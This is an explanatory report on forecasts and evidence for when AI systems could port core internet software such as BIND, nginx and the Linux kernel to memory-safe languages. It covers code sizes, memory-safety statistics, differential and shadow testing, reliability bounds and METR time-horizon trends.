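# When AI could rebuild core internet infrastructure: forecasts and evidence

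## What rebuilding core internet infrastructure would involve

Core internet infrastructure is the software that most internet traffic depends on: operating-system kernels, name servers, encryption libraries, web servers and routing daemons (background programs that work out where packets go next). Many of these programs are open source and more than twenty years old. Much of their code is in C, a language from the early 1970s that leaves memory management to the programmer, and memory mistakes cause a large share of the security holes in such software. Engineers have long known that they could prevent these mistakes by rewriting the code in a language that rules them out, but few projects tried because the work took many skilled people a long time. Language models can now write and test code, so the work is taking less human effort. It is not yet clear how soon AI systems could rewrite this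 software well enough to replace it.

### The programs behind one web page

When someone types the address of a news site, the browser needs the numeric IP address that matches the name. Name servers supply it through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's distributed directory. BIND is the best-known name server, and *CornerCase* (2026), a study of automated tests for network software, lists it as the de facto standard. The nonprofit Internet Systems Consortium (ISC) maintains it. According to ISC (2023), the first lines of code in the current version, BIND 9, date from 1998.

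The browser's packets then cross several companies' networks. Routers at the borders use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. FRRouting is open-source software that implements BGP and other routing protocols. *RFCAudit* (2025), a study of bugs in protocol software, reports that NVIDIA and Orange run it in production. Large carriers also use routers with closed-source software, which counts of open-source code leave out.

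Once a browser connects to a site's server, the two must agree on encryption keys before the server sends a page. The server often uses the OpenSSL library for this. Web server software such as nginx then reads the browser's request and returns the page. The Linux kernel runs beneath these programs, passing packets between them and the network card and allocating memory and processor time.

The broadest source for project sizes is a 2024 count of 172 critical open-source projects by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, with the FBI and agencies in Australia and Canada. It doesn't cover BIND or FRRouting, so the BIND figure below comes from ISC's *BIND 9 Refactoring* and the FRRouting figure from a listing of its March 2021 source code at DragonFly BSD. For the kernel, the Linux writer sk ran four counting tools on the June 2026 development version (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*).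 Two of the language shares come from Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects.

| Step | Program | Main language | Approximate lines | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | BIND | C (76%, Open Hub) | 690,000 (about 2016) | ISC |
| Routing | FRRouting | C (72%, Open Hub) | 460,000 (2021) | DragonFly BSD, summed |
| Encryption | OpenSSL | C (60% memory-unsafe) | 989,000 (2024) | CISA |
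| Web server | nginx | C (99% memory-unsafe) | 166,000 (2024) | CISA |
| Kernel | Linux | C (95% memory-unsafe in 2024) | 32.4 million (2026) | sk |

These counts do not all cover the same kinds of code. CISA's include test code, for instance, while the FRRouting sum covers only the daemons, their shared library and a few tools. But the proportions are roughly clear, since the first four programs total about 2.3 million lines and the kernel has fourteen times as many. Much of the kernel has little to do with serving web pages, though. Leemhuis reported in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that drivers make up more than half of it, and the AMD graphics driver alone has about 6.35 million lines. So "rewriting Linux" could mean rewriting the whole tree or only the much smaller part that a web server needs, and a forecast that does not specify which is hard to score.

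Length also gives a crude idea of the human effort involved. ISC estimated BIND at 138 person-years using Cocomo, a formula that infers effort from line counts. One of sk's counting tools applied the same kind of formula to the kernel and estimated a cost of $1.47 billion. Both figures are inferred from code length rather than from records of actual work, and they give little indication of how hard a given line was to get right.

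### Memory safety and the 70% estimate

Alex Gaynor's *Introduction to Memory Unsafety for VPs of Engineering* starts with the example of a to-do list with ten items. If a program tries to read an eleventh item, it should get an error. In C, it gets whatever is in memory after the tenth, unless the programmer remembered to write a check.

Writing past the end is worse. Suppose a name server sets aside 64 bytes for a host name and copies in whatever arrives. When an attacker sends 100 bytes, the last 36 overwrite the neighboring data. If that data includes the address where the program will resume after the copy, the attacker can choose what the program does next. This is called a buffer overflow, and the internet worm of 1988 used one, as F5's *Beyond the C* recounts.

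Memory safety is a guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory it should not. Rust, the intended language in most rewriting plans, provides it in two ways. The compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, and the running program checks each array access against the array's length. In Rust, the 100-byte copy would normally stop the program with an error. The name server would then be down, but the attacker would not have taken it over.

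The guarantee does not apply inside code that the programmer marks "unsafe", which low-level software sometimes needs, for example to access hardware. In 2024, the C++ specialist Herb Sutter cited research that found such code in 30% to 50% of Rust packages. A kernel in Rust would therefore still have some sections where the old kind of mistake is possible, but the labels would show reviewers where to look.

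The usual estimate of how much all this would help is that about 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code are memory faults. The figure comes from a talk by Matt Miller of Microsoft, and Microsoft's *What if we could eliminate an entire class of vulnerabilities* (2019) made it widely known. It is the share of all vulnerabilities to which Microsoft assigned a CVE, the public identifier for a known security flaw. Microsoft (2019) added that the share had barely changed in more than a decade, despite better tools and training.

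Gaynor's *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security* lists similar counts from other organizations: 173 of 261 flaws that Apple fixed in iOS 12 (66.3%), 213 of 298 in macOS Mojave (71.5%), about 70% of serious bugs in Chrome, and 65% of the CVEs behind six months of Ubuntu's Linux kernel updates. The estimate is unusually solid for a claim about programming languages because different companies, working in different ways, got nearly the same answer.

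It is solid within limits. Gaynor's rule covers codebases of millions of lines. Of the five programs above, only the kernel is that large, so the share for nginx or BIND could well be different. Sutter objects to how people read the number. He knows of no security expert who thinks that moving all the world's code to safe languages would cut breaches by 70%, because many of the worst breaches come from stolen credentials, misconfigured servers or flaws like Log4j, which was in a library written in Java, a memory-safe language. He also warns that CVEs are a poor measure, since organizations report them selectively and many are hard to exploit. A more important limit here is that Gaynor's comparison assumes other kinds of bug stay as common as before when the language changes. That seems fair for a careful human rewrite, but it leaves out the new logic errors that a hurried translation might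 add.

### Patching, porting and redesigning

There are three ways to make an old program safer. A patch corrects one fault and leaves the rest of the code alone. A port translates the program into another language and keeps its behavior. A fresh design starts again from what the program is supposed to do. Ports and fresh designs both count as rewrites because they replace the code.

Patching a single fault takes little work, but the patching never ends. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues for translating code into Rust for this reason. According to the proposal, translation removes most memory faults at once, including those nobody has found yet, while other flaws have to be fixed case by case.

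BIND has itself been rewritten from scratch. ISC (2018) recalled that BIND 8 had accumulated many CVEs and that new requirements, including signed DNS answers, longer internet addresses and multiprocessor machines, forced a new architecture. The rewrite, BIND 9, began in 1998 and was first released in September 2000. It also became complicated over time. According to ISC's *The History of BIND*, one central function had 453 separate paths through it by 2017, and ISC began breaking up such functions.

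The main argument for porting an existing program is that a port is easier to check than a new program. The programmers of a new program have to decide the right output for every input, and written standards settle only part of that. *RFCAudit* examined protocol implementations of 5,200 to 17,300 lines, based on standards of 19 to 54 pages, so much of what those programs do must come from their programmers' choices. With a port, those choices are already in the old program. An engineer can send the same query to both versions and compare the answers, which is called differential testing. Any mismatch is either a mistake in the new code or an intended change.

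*I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, by Julien Danjou, describes how his company moved a small project, a command-line tool, from Python to Rust one command at a time, with a model writing both the Rust and the tests. Using a model to test its own code would normally be a problem, but here the Python version was still in production and defined the correct behavior. Danjou adds that he would not work this way on a system he could not test thoroughly, or where "probably correct" is not good enough, and both conditions fairly describe a kernel.

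Comparing the new program's output with the old program's also has limits. When an input triggers a buffer overflow, the old program's output is garbage, so someone has to decide what the new version should do instead. An encryption library can match the old output and still be insecure. If the time a calculation takes depends on the secret key, an attacker who measures that time can learn something about the key. The comparison also covers only the code paths that the test inputs reach, and ISC acknowledged that it could not test every path through some of BIND's code.

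### Four milestones

"AI can rewrite the internet's infrastructure" could describe at least four states of the world, which would probably arrive years apart.

1. Working copy: AI produces a replacement that passes the original program's tests.
2. Accepted replacement: maintainers and users agree that the new version can stand in for one major project.
3. Large-scale rewriting: accepted replacements exist for most critical libraries, on the order of 100 million lines.
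4. General service: the replacements, and no longer the originals, carry most traffic.

Building a working copy of infrastructure software depends mainly on the models' capabilities and the quality of the original software's tests. Getting it accepted depends on the time and trust of a few maintainers. BIND, for example, had 26 contributors in the year to July 2026, according to Open Hub. Getting it into general use depends on thousands of operators, who already have working systems and reasons not to change them. IFP, which wants 100 million lines of code secured before 2030, concedes that deployment would remain a bottleneck after the code is written.

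Safer name servers already exist, but they have not displaced BIND, which is still the de facto standard. *CornerCase* includes two that are written in memory-safe languages, Hickory DNS in Rust and CoreDNS in Go. Operators may have good reasons for staying with BIND, since the newer programs do not offer all the same features.

Reaching the third milestone, 100 million lines, would require rewriting either the largest and hardest codebases or a very large number of small ones. CISA counted 174 million lines in memory-unsafe languages across its 172 projects, but that total includes the Linux kernel and three near copies of it. Counting the kernel once leaves about 103 million lines, more than half of which belong to Linux, Chromium and Firefox. It would take more than 2,000 libraries the size of the compression library zlib, which has 44,000 lines, to reach 100 million.

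The original programs also keep changing. Between Linux 7.1 and the first test version of 7.2, the kernel gained about 563,000 lines by sk's count, more than three times the length of nginx. A port that takes a year would reproduce a version that is already a year old, and a person or an AI would have to keep it up to date. A single date for "AI rewrites the infrastructure" leaves out all of this, as well as the possibility that nginx could pass a milestone long before Linux does.

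### What "automate" means

The word covers several arrangements. All of them involve an agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop to write, run and correct code. They differ in how much of the result a person reads.

In the most cautious approach, one engineer reads every change an agent makes. Danjou estimates that the model could have produced the code for his port in a few days, but the port took three weeks to a month because he read every change. With less oversight, one engineer supervises many agents, checks test results and reads samples of the code. With less still, agents review each other's work, and people only choose the target and approve the release. With no human involvement, agents would also pick the projects, publish the replacements and answer bug reports. IFP's proposal is closer to the cautious end, with a staff of tens and a final review of the output by security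 and Rust experts.

How long a rebuild would take depends heavily on whether people must read all the code. Danjou's port involved more than forty changes of a few hundred lines each, or perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 lines in a month, read by someone who was also running a company. At that pace, one reader would need most of a year or longer for nginx and roughly 130 to 270 years for the kernel. A full-time expert would read faster, but kernel code is much harder to read than the code of a command-line tool. If people must read everything, faster models soon stop shortening the schedule, which then depends on the number of qualified readers. Otherwise, it depends on what evidence could persuade maintainers to accept code that no person has read.

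## How reliability can be shown for rewritten software

Maintainers who accept code that no person has read must judge it by how it behaves. For a port, that mostly means comparing its behavior with the original's. How much confidence this gives them depends on the source and number of the test inputs.

### Test suites, fuzzing and live traffic

Every mature project has a test suite, a set of inputs with the expected result for each. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) lists three sources of such tests: developers who know the weak spots, commercial suites that check conformance to a standard, and customers' complaints. A port that passes all these tests handles the cases that people foresaw or that once went wrong. A coverage tool can list the lines of code that the tests never run.

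Fuzzing adds millions of generated inputs that nobody foresaw. A crash is always a failure, so a fuzzer can detect it automatically. Checking any other result requires knowing what the program should have done, and nobody can work that out by hand for millions of inputs. Testers call a source of correct answers an oracle. Differential testing of a port uses the original program as the oracle.

The quality of the generated inputs matters as much as their number. When McKeeman tested C compilers, he found that random characters rarely got past the first stage, which splits text into words. He therefore built generators at seven levels, from random characters up to complete programs that compile, run and print results worth comparing. A name server will likewise reject random bytes as malformed almost at once, so a generator has to produce valid queries about domains that exist in the test setup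 to reach the code that follows aliases or checks signatures.

The method works well on modern code. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses it on Cedar, a language for access rules, by comparing Cedar's production Rust code with a smaller formal model. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* (Shah, 2024) reports 25 bugs found by random differential testing and 4 by failed proofs. Each comparison takes only about 12 microseconds, according to figures from Lean, whose proof language AWS now uses for the model.

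Even good test generators miss things that real users do, and real traffic can cover some of them. An operator can replay recorded requests through the old and new programs, or run the new one as a shadow. In a shadow run, both programs receive live requests, users get only the old program's answers, and the operator logs every difference.

The best-documented case is the AWS authorization engine, which decides whether to allow each request to a cloud service and runs a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how AWS replaced it in 2024 after four years of work. The new engine had only 3,303 lines of Java. The team first proved that its source code met a written specification and compared it with the old engine on existing tests and generated inputs. Throughout 2023, they ran it in shadow alongside the old engine,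 starting with 0.1% of requests and rising to 100%.

The shadow runs exposed seven more mismatches. In one, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates, reasoning that changes to cloud policies take seconds to spread. The old engine kept them, so some decisions differed. The eighth version made the same decisions as the old engine on 10<sup>15</sup> requests. AWS switched to it, kept the old engine running as a shadow for another month, saw no differences and turned the old engine off.

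At a billion requests a second, 10<sup>15</sup> comparisons could take as little as twelve days. Much of the year therefore probably went into finding and fixing differences, which AI might speed up. But the engine was easy to shadow because it takes a request and returns an answer, as a name server does. A kernel is harder to shadow because it writes to disks and controls hardware, and two kernels cannot both do that for the same request.

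### The rule of three

Suppose the new name server gives a wrong answer to a fraction *p* of queries, and each query is an independent draw from the same traffic. The chance that *n* queries in a row all come out right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After a clean run of *n*, the usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value left solves

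(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* independent trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

A name server that answers 100,000 queries a second handles 8.64 billion a day. If one answer in a billion is wrong, it gives about nine wrong answers a day. To show that the error rate is no higher than that, an engineer needs three billion queries with matching answers, and the server receives that many queries in a little over eight hours. At Cedar's speed, a single processor core could do the comparisons in ten hours.

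| Target failure rate | Wrong answers from this server | Clean queries needed | Time to collect them live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million queries | 8,640 a day | 3 million | 30 seconds |
| 1 in a billion queries | about 9 a day | 3 billion | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 in a trillion queries | about 3 a year | 3 trillion | 347 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 1 in 114,000 years | 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 342,000 years |

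By this rule, a system must run for three days without failure to rule out a rate above one failure a day, and for three years to rule out a rate above one a year. A thousand servers can collect three years of traffic in about 26 hours, but more servers also produce more failures in total. Even the 10<sup>15</sup> requests AWS handled without failure don't rule out one wrong decision every four days at a billion requests a second.

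The bound is also an average over traffic. If a record type appears once in ten billion queries, a server that fails on it every time would probably still handle three billion queries without an error. Those failures would all affect the people who depend on that record type.

Software tests can be less independent than they appear. A name server keeps a cache, so its answer to one query can depend on earlier ones. Some faults also appear only after a long run. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days, and an eight-hour replay won't reach that point unless the engineer fakes the clock. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied the independence assumption for a nuclear plant's protection system. They concluded that the assumption can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic,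 because software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test.

The count also has to restart when engineers change the code. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only another long run without failures can restore confidence. AWS in effect did this, since its 10<sup>15</sup> matching requests all came from the final version. When an agent can produce a new version every hour, the run needed to restore confidence may take far longer than the fix.

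### Limits on testing for very high reliability

The last row of the table uses the reliability figure that Littlewood and Strigini quote for catastrophic failures in airliners. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked through a similar requirement at NASA, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy under test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. If ten thousand copies were tested together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

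They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extend the line. For one experimental program, the line reached the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but the expected wait for the 23rd bug alone was 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will almost never fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

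Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. This matters for AI rewrites because an obvious way to check a port is to have a second model write another and compare the two. Neither paper deals with language models, but models that learned from much the same code seem more likely than separate human teams to make the same mistakes. Agreement between two ports is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and comparing a port with the original software remains a better check.

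Testing also yields less as a program improves, because testers find and fix the most frequent faults first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that raising the average time between failures 3.6-fold took nearly twelve times as much total testing. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults appeared only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. On a million machines, each such fault would appear about 200 times a year. A rewrite starts without the decades of widespread use that have exposed faults in programs such as Linux.

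Researchers are still studying whether a program's reliability record can count in part as evidence for a port of it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods for carrying evidence across a software change if there is reason to think the change was an improvement. Porting to Rust gives such a reason for memory faults. For other faults, the maintainer would first have to show that the port is faithful to the original.

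In a later reply, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini held that their basic message was still valid but that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. More of the doubt now concerns the test equipment and the oracle that judges the results. They also said that their earlier paper set no fixed limit on the reliability that can be shown, although it is commonly read as saying that no software can be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

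For internet infrastructure, the 1993 results seem best read as a limit on testing that depends on how reliable the software must be. Few operators require a name server to be as reliable as an airliner, since a client that gets no answer can retry. One wrong answer in a billion may be good enough, and tests can show that rate in a day. But for a fault that takes down every server at once, the required rate may well be too low to test.

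### Attackers choose the inputs

A fault might occur only when an eight-byte field holds one particular value out of 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. A test with three billion random values would have about a one in six billion chance of triggering it. The rule of three would give a correct bound, and the failure rate in ordinary use would be close to zero. But an attacker who reads the source code could trigger the fault on the first try, and then on every server that runs the program.

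Reliability statistics fail under attack because they describe a program together with its users. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, and they were considering only ordinary differences between sites. An attack changes the environment in an extreme way, since the rarest input may become the most common one.

Fuzzing resembles an attack more closely than tests that sample normal use, because many fuzzers search for weak points by keeping the inputs that reach new code and varying them. Still, a week of fuzzing without a crash doesn't translate into a probability of failure. Comparing the port with the original also misses any security flaw that the port copies faithfully, because the two outputs will match.

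Attackers can choose any input, so protection against them has to cover every input. Memory-safe languages provide this for memory errors, except in code marked "unsafe", and formal verification can provide it for the properties in its specification. For other flaws, an operator can only look at how hard capable people and tools have tried to break the program.

### Behavior that others rely on

On January 8, 2026, Cloudflare broke name lookups for some users of 1.1.1.1, its public DNS service. The bug was in Rust code and was unrelated to memory safety. Neuteboom's *What came first* traces the bug to an edit that replaced four lines with one to save memory.

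Many site names are aliases. An answer about www.example.com may contain one record that makes it an alias for cdn.example.com and another that gives the numeric address of cdn.example.com. Cloudflare's old code put the alias record first, but its new code sometimes put it last. Most client software could handle either order, but glibc, a C library in common use on Linux, reads the list only once, from the top. When the address came first, glibc skipped it because it had not yet read the alias record linking the two names. It then reached the alias with no records left to read, and treated the answer as empty. The change also sent three models of Cisco switch into reboot loops.

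The governing standard, from 1987, does not clearly require either order, so Cloudflare had no test for the order. The change spent four weeks in the company's test environment before release, and nobody noticed. Cloudflare has since restored the old order and proposed a clarification that would make it part of the standard.

A byte-by-byte comparison of old and new answers would have caught the change. But engineers often relax such comparisons because two programs can give different answers that are both right, as McKeeman noted of C compilers. Under the 1987 standard, the order of records with the same name and type does not matter. An engineer who therefore sorted all the records before comparing them would have passed the faulty version. A shadow run also can't show how a Cisco switch would react to the new program's answers, because users never receive them.

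This is a reason for an AI port to copy the original's behavior even where it looks pointless. The Cloudflare edit made the code shorter and more efficient, and a reviewer of a rewrite might well have welcomed it.

### Evidence at each milestone

Before accepting a rewrite as a working copy, a cautious operator would want it to pass the original test suite, unaltered, and some tests that the model did not see while writing the code. The operator would also want a list of the lines that no test reached, and a long differential fuzzing run on valid inputs, with an explanation for every mismatch. Computers can do most of this unattended, so it should delay the date only slightly.

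Before accepting rewritten software, an operator should see how it handles shadow traffic (copies of real requests) from several sites. The test should run for at least some weeks to expose slow faults, and only results from after the last fix should count. The operator should also see which differences between the old and new software the comparison ignored, since the Cloudflare fault could have been among them. To judge security, the operator also needs to know how much "unsafe" code remains and what outside specialists found when they attacked the program.

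At the scale of 100 million lines, operators cannot study each library this closely and would have to rely partly on the record of the process that produced it. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, with nothing else known about it, has a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding next time. Ten successes in a row give a 92% chance, and 98 give 99%. Even at 99%, about 20 out of 2,000 libraries would be bad. Human teams rarely complete enough similar projects for the formula to help much, whereas an AI system might port hundreds of libraries in a year. But the formula assumes that the projects are alike and the method stays the same, so success with compression libraries would be weak evidence about a kernel, and a new model would arguably need to build its own record.

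A rewritten program should enter general service gradually, with the old program ready to take over. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a formal version of this called confidence bootstrapping, which uses a cautious estimate of future failure-free running to limit each stage. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case estimates of this type. Each stage must also last long enough for users' complaints to arrive. Cloudflare's faulty release took about 18 hours to reach 90% of its servers, and the company declared an incident 39 minutes later.

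## Trends in the length of programming tasks AI completes

How soon a model could port a name server depends on how large a programming job models can finish. The best-known measure of this comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which rates a job by how long it takes a skilled person. The length of job that models can finish has been doubling every few months, and extending the trend to a full year of human work gives dates from late 2027 to 2031. Those dates are for tasks like METR's, and porting a name server differs from them in ways that could make the real date earlier or later.

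### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing how long people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, timed people with relevant expertise on a mix of software and research tasks. Those tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

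METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people to complete, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people it hires to do the tasks have about five years of experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

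An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. It is simplest to write in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = (*h* / *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *k* sets how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

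A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success can be well above or below 50% on individual tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

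Given the split METR found, letting GPT-5 retry until the tests pass could probably not get it much past two-thirds of the tasks. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, seven attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time.

### The series so far

The table below combines METR's own figures with those from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026); AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026); and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR.

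| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | AXRP |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
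| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluated) | at least 16 hours | METR |

Small differences between rows mean little because the figures come from two versions of the task suite. METR (2026) introduced the second version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January and re-estimated 14 models on it. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

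The last two rows are much less certain than the others. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and it has few long tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

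METR has since tried to extend the scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new evaluations and concludes in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The update also found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Mythos Preview is therefore a dated starting point for extrapolation, but it is the last point on the 1.1 scale and the one most published comparisons use.

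### Three doubling times

Estimates of the doubling time differ mainly because analysts start the trend line in different years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019. In its 1.1 results, METR found a similar doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Many people now use four months, which METR suggested in 2025 as a possible rate for 2024. Newsroom America gives four months as the rate in METR's earlier plot.

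Errors in the human times probably don't explain the gap between these figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, a bias that remains untested.

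Doubling the length of a task may not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve relating task length to difficulty. He found that tasks get hardly any harder for models as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

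By Lee's figures, the leading models took 21 months to get from 4-minute to 40-minute tasks, mostly across the easy stretch, and then 14 months to get from 40-minute to 12-hour tasks. So if the 12-hour figure is roughly right, the underlying speed-up may be greater than the chart suggests.

In January 2026, Cotra, who follows this trend closely, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

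### From 16 hours to a person-year

A person-year is about 2,000 working hours, or 125 times 16 hours. That is about seven doublings, since 2<sup>7</sup> is 128. Seven doublings would take 28 months from Mythos Preview's evaluation in March 2026 if each takes four months, and 49 months if each takes seven.

Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success is lower, at about 3.1 hours. That leaves about 9.3 doublings, which would take 37 months at the faster rate and 65 at the slower. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts this horizon at 4 hours, which would bring the dates forward by only one to three months.

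| Starting point | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 7.0 | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 3.1 hours, 80% success | 9.3 | June 2028 | April 2029 | August 2031 |

These dates are calculated by assuming a correct starting point and a constant doubling time. Both assumptions are doubtful, so the dates are not a forecast. The starting point of sixteen hours is a lower bound, so the true figure may be higher. For Opus 4.6, the ends of the confidence interval are 3.6 doublings apart. If the starting point had an interval that wide, the resulting dates would span about 15 months, even with a four-month doubling time.

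The pace could also rise. On November 5, 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. If time horizons also began to double twice as fast, and kept doing so, 28 months would become 14. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Naam points out that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain.

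The pace could also slow. METR replies that an exponential fits its 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve, and that it has seen no slowdown. It also concedes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The data therefore can't be used to locate a ceiling or to rule one out.

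Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that uses Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate the horizon of the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours. By November 2026, eight months after the Mythos Preview evaluation, doubling every seven months would give a horizon of 35 hours, and doubling every four months would give 64. If Todd's estimate refers to 50% success, it fits the slower rate better, but it is weak evidence because he inferred it from an index rather than from timed tasks.

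### Why the curve can't show high reliability

Half of all attempts failing is a poor standard for infrastructure, and it is tempting to read a 99% horizon off the same curve. Claude Opus 4.5 shows what happens. On METR's older suite, its horizon was 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Since 80% success means odds of 4 to 1,

4 = (289 / 27)<sup>*k*</sup>, so *k* ≈ 0.585.

At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1. Solving the same equation for *t* gives

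*t* = 289 / 99<sup>1/0.585</sup> ≈ 0.11 minutes,

or about 7 seconds.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, proposed a different curve in 2025. He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive sample, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

*p* = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

For 99% success, *t* is 1.45% of *h*, which for Opus 4.5 is about 4 minutes.

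| Success rate | METR's logistic curve, extended | Ord's constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.13 seconds | 25 seconds |

The two curves have the same horizon at a 50% success rate, but their horizons differ by a factor of 37 at 99% and nearly 200 at 99.9%. Most of that difference comes from the choice of formula, because METR measured very little at those success rates.

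Neither formula is reliable here. Ord's gives 93 minutes at 80%, more than three times METR's estimate, probably because failures depend on the task as well as its length, which gives the curve a long, shallow slope. GPT-5, for example, never solved a third of the tasks. Extending the logistic curve from 27 minutes down to 7 seconds is also unreliable, because it passes through a range where Fithian found that task length barely matters.

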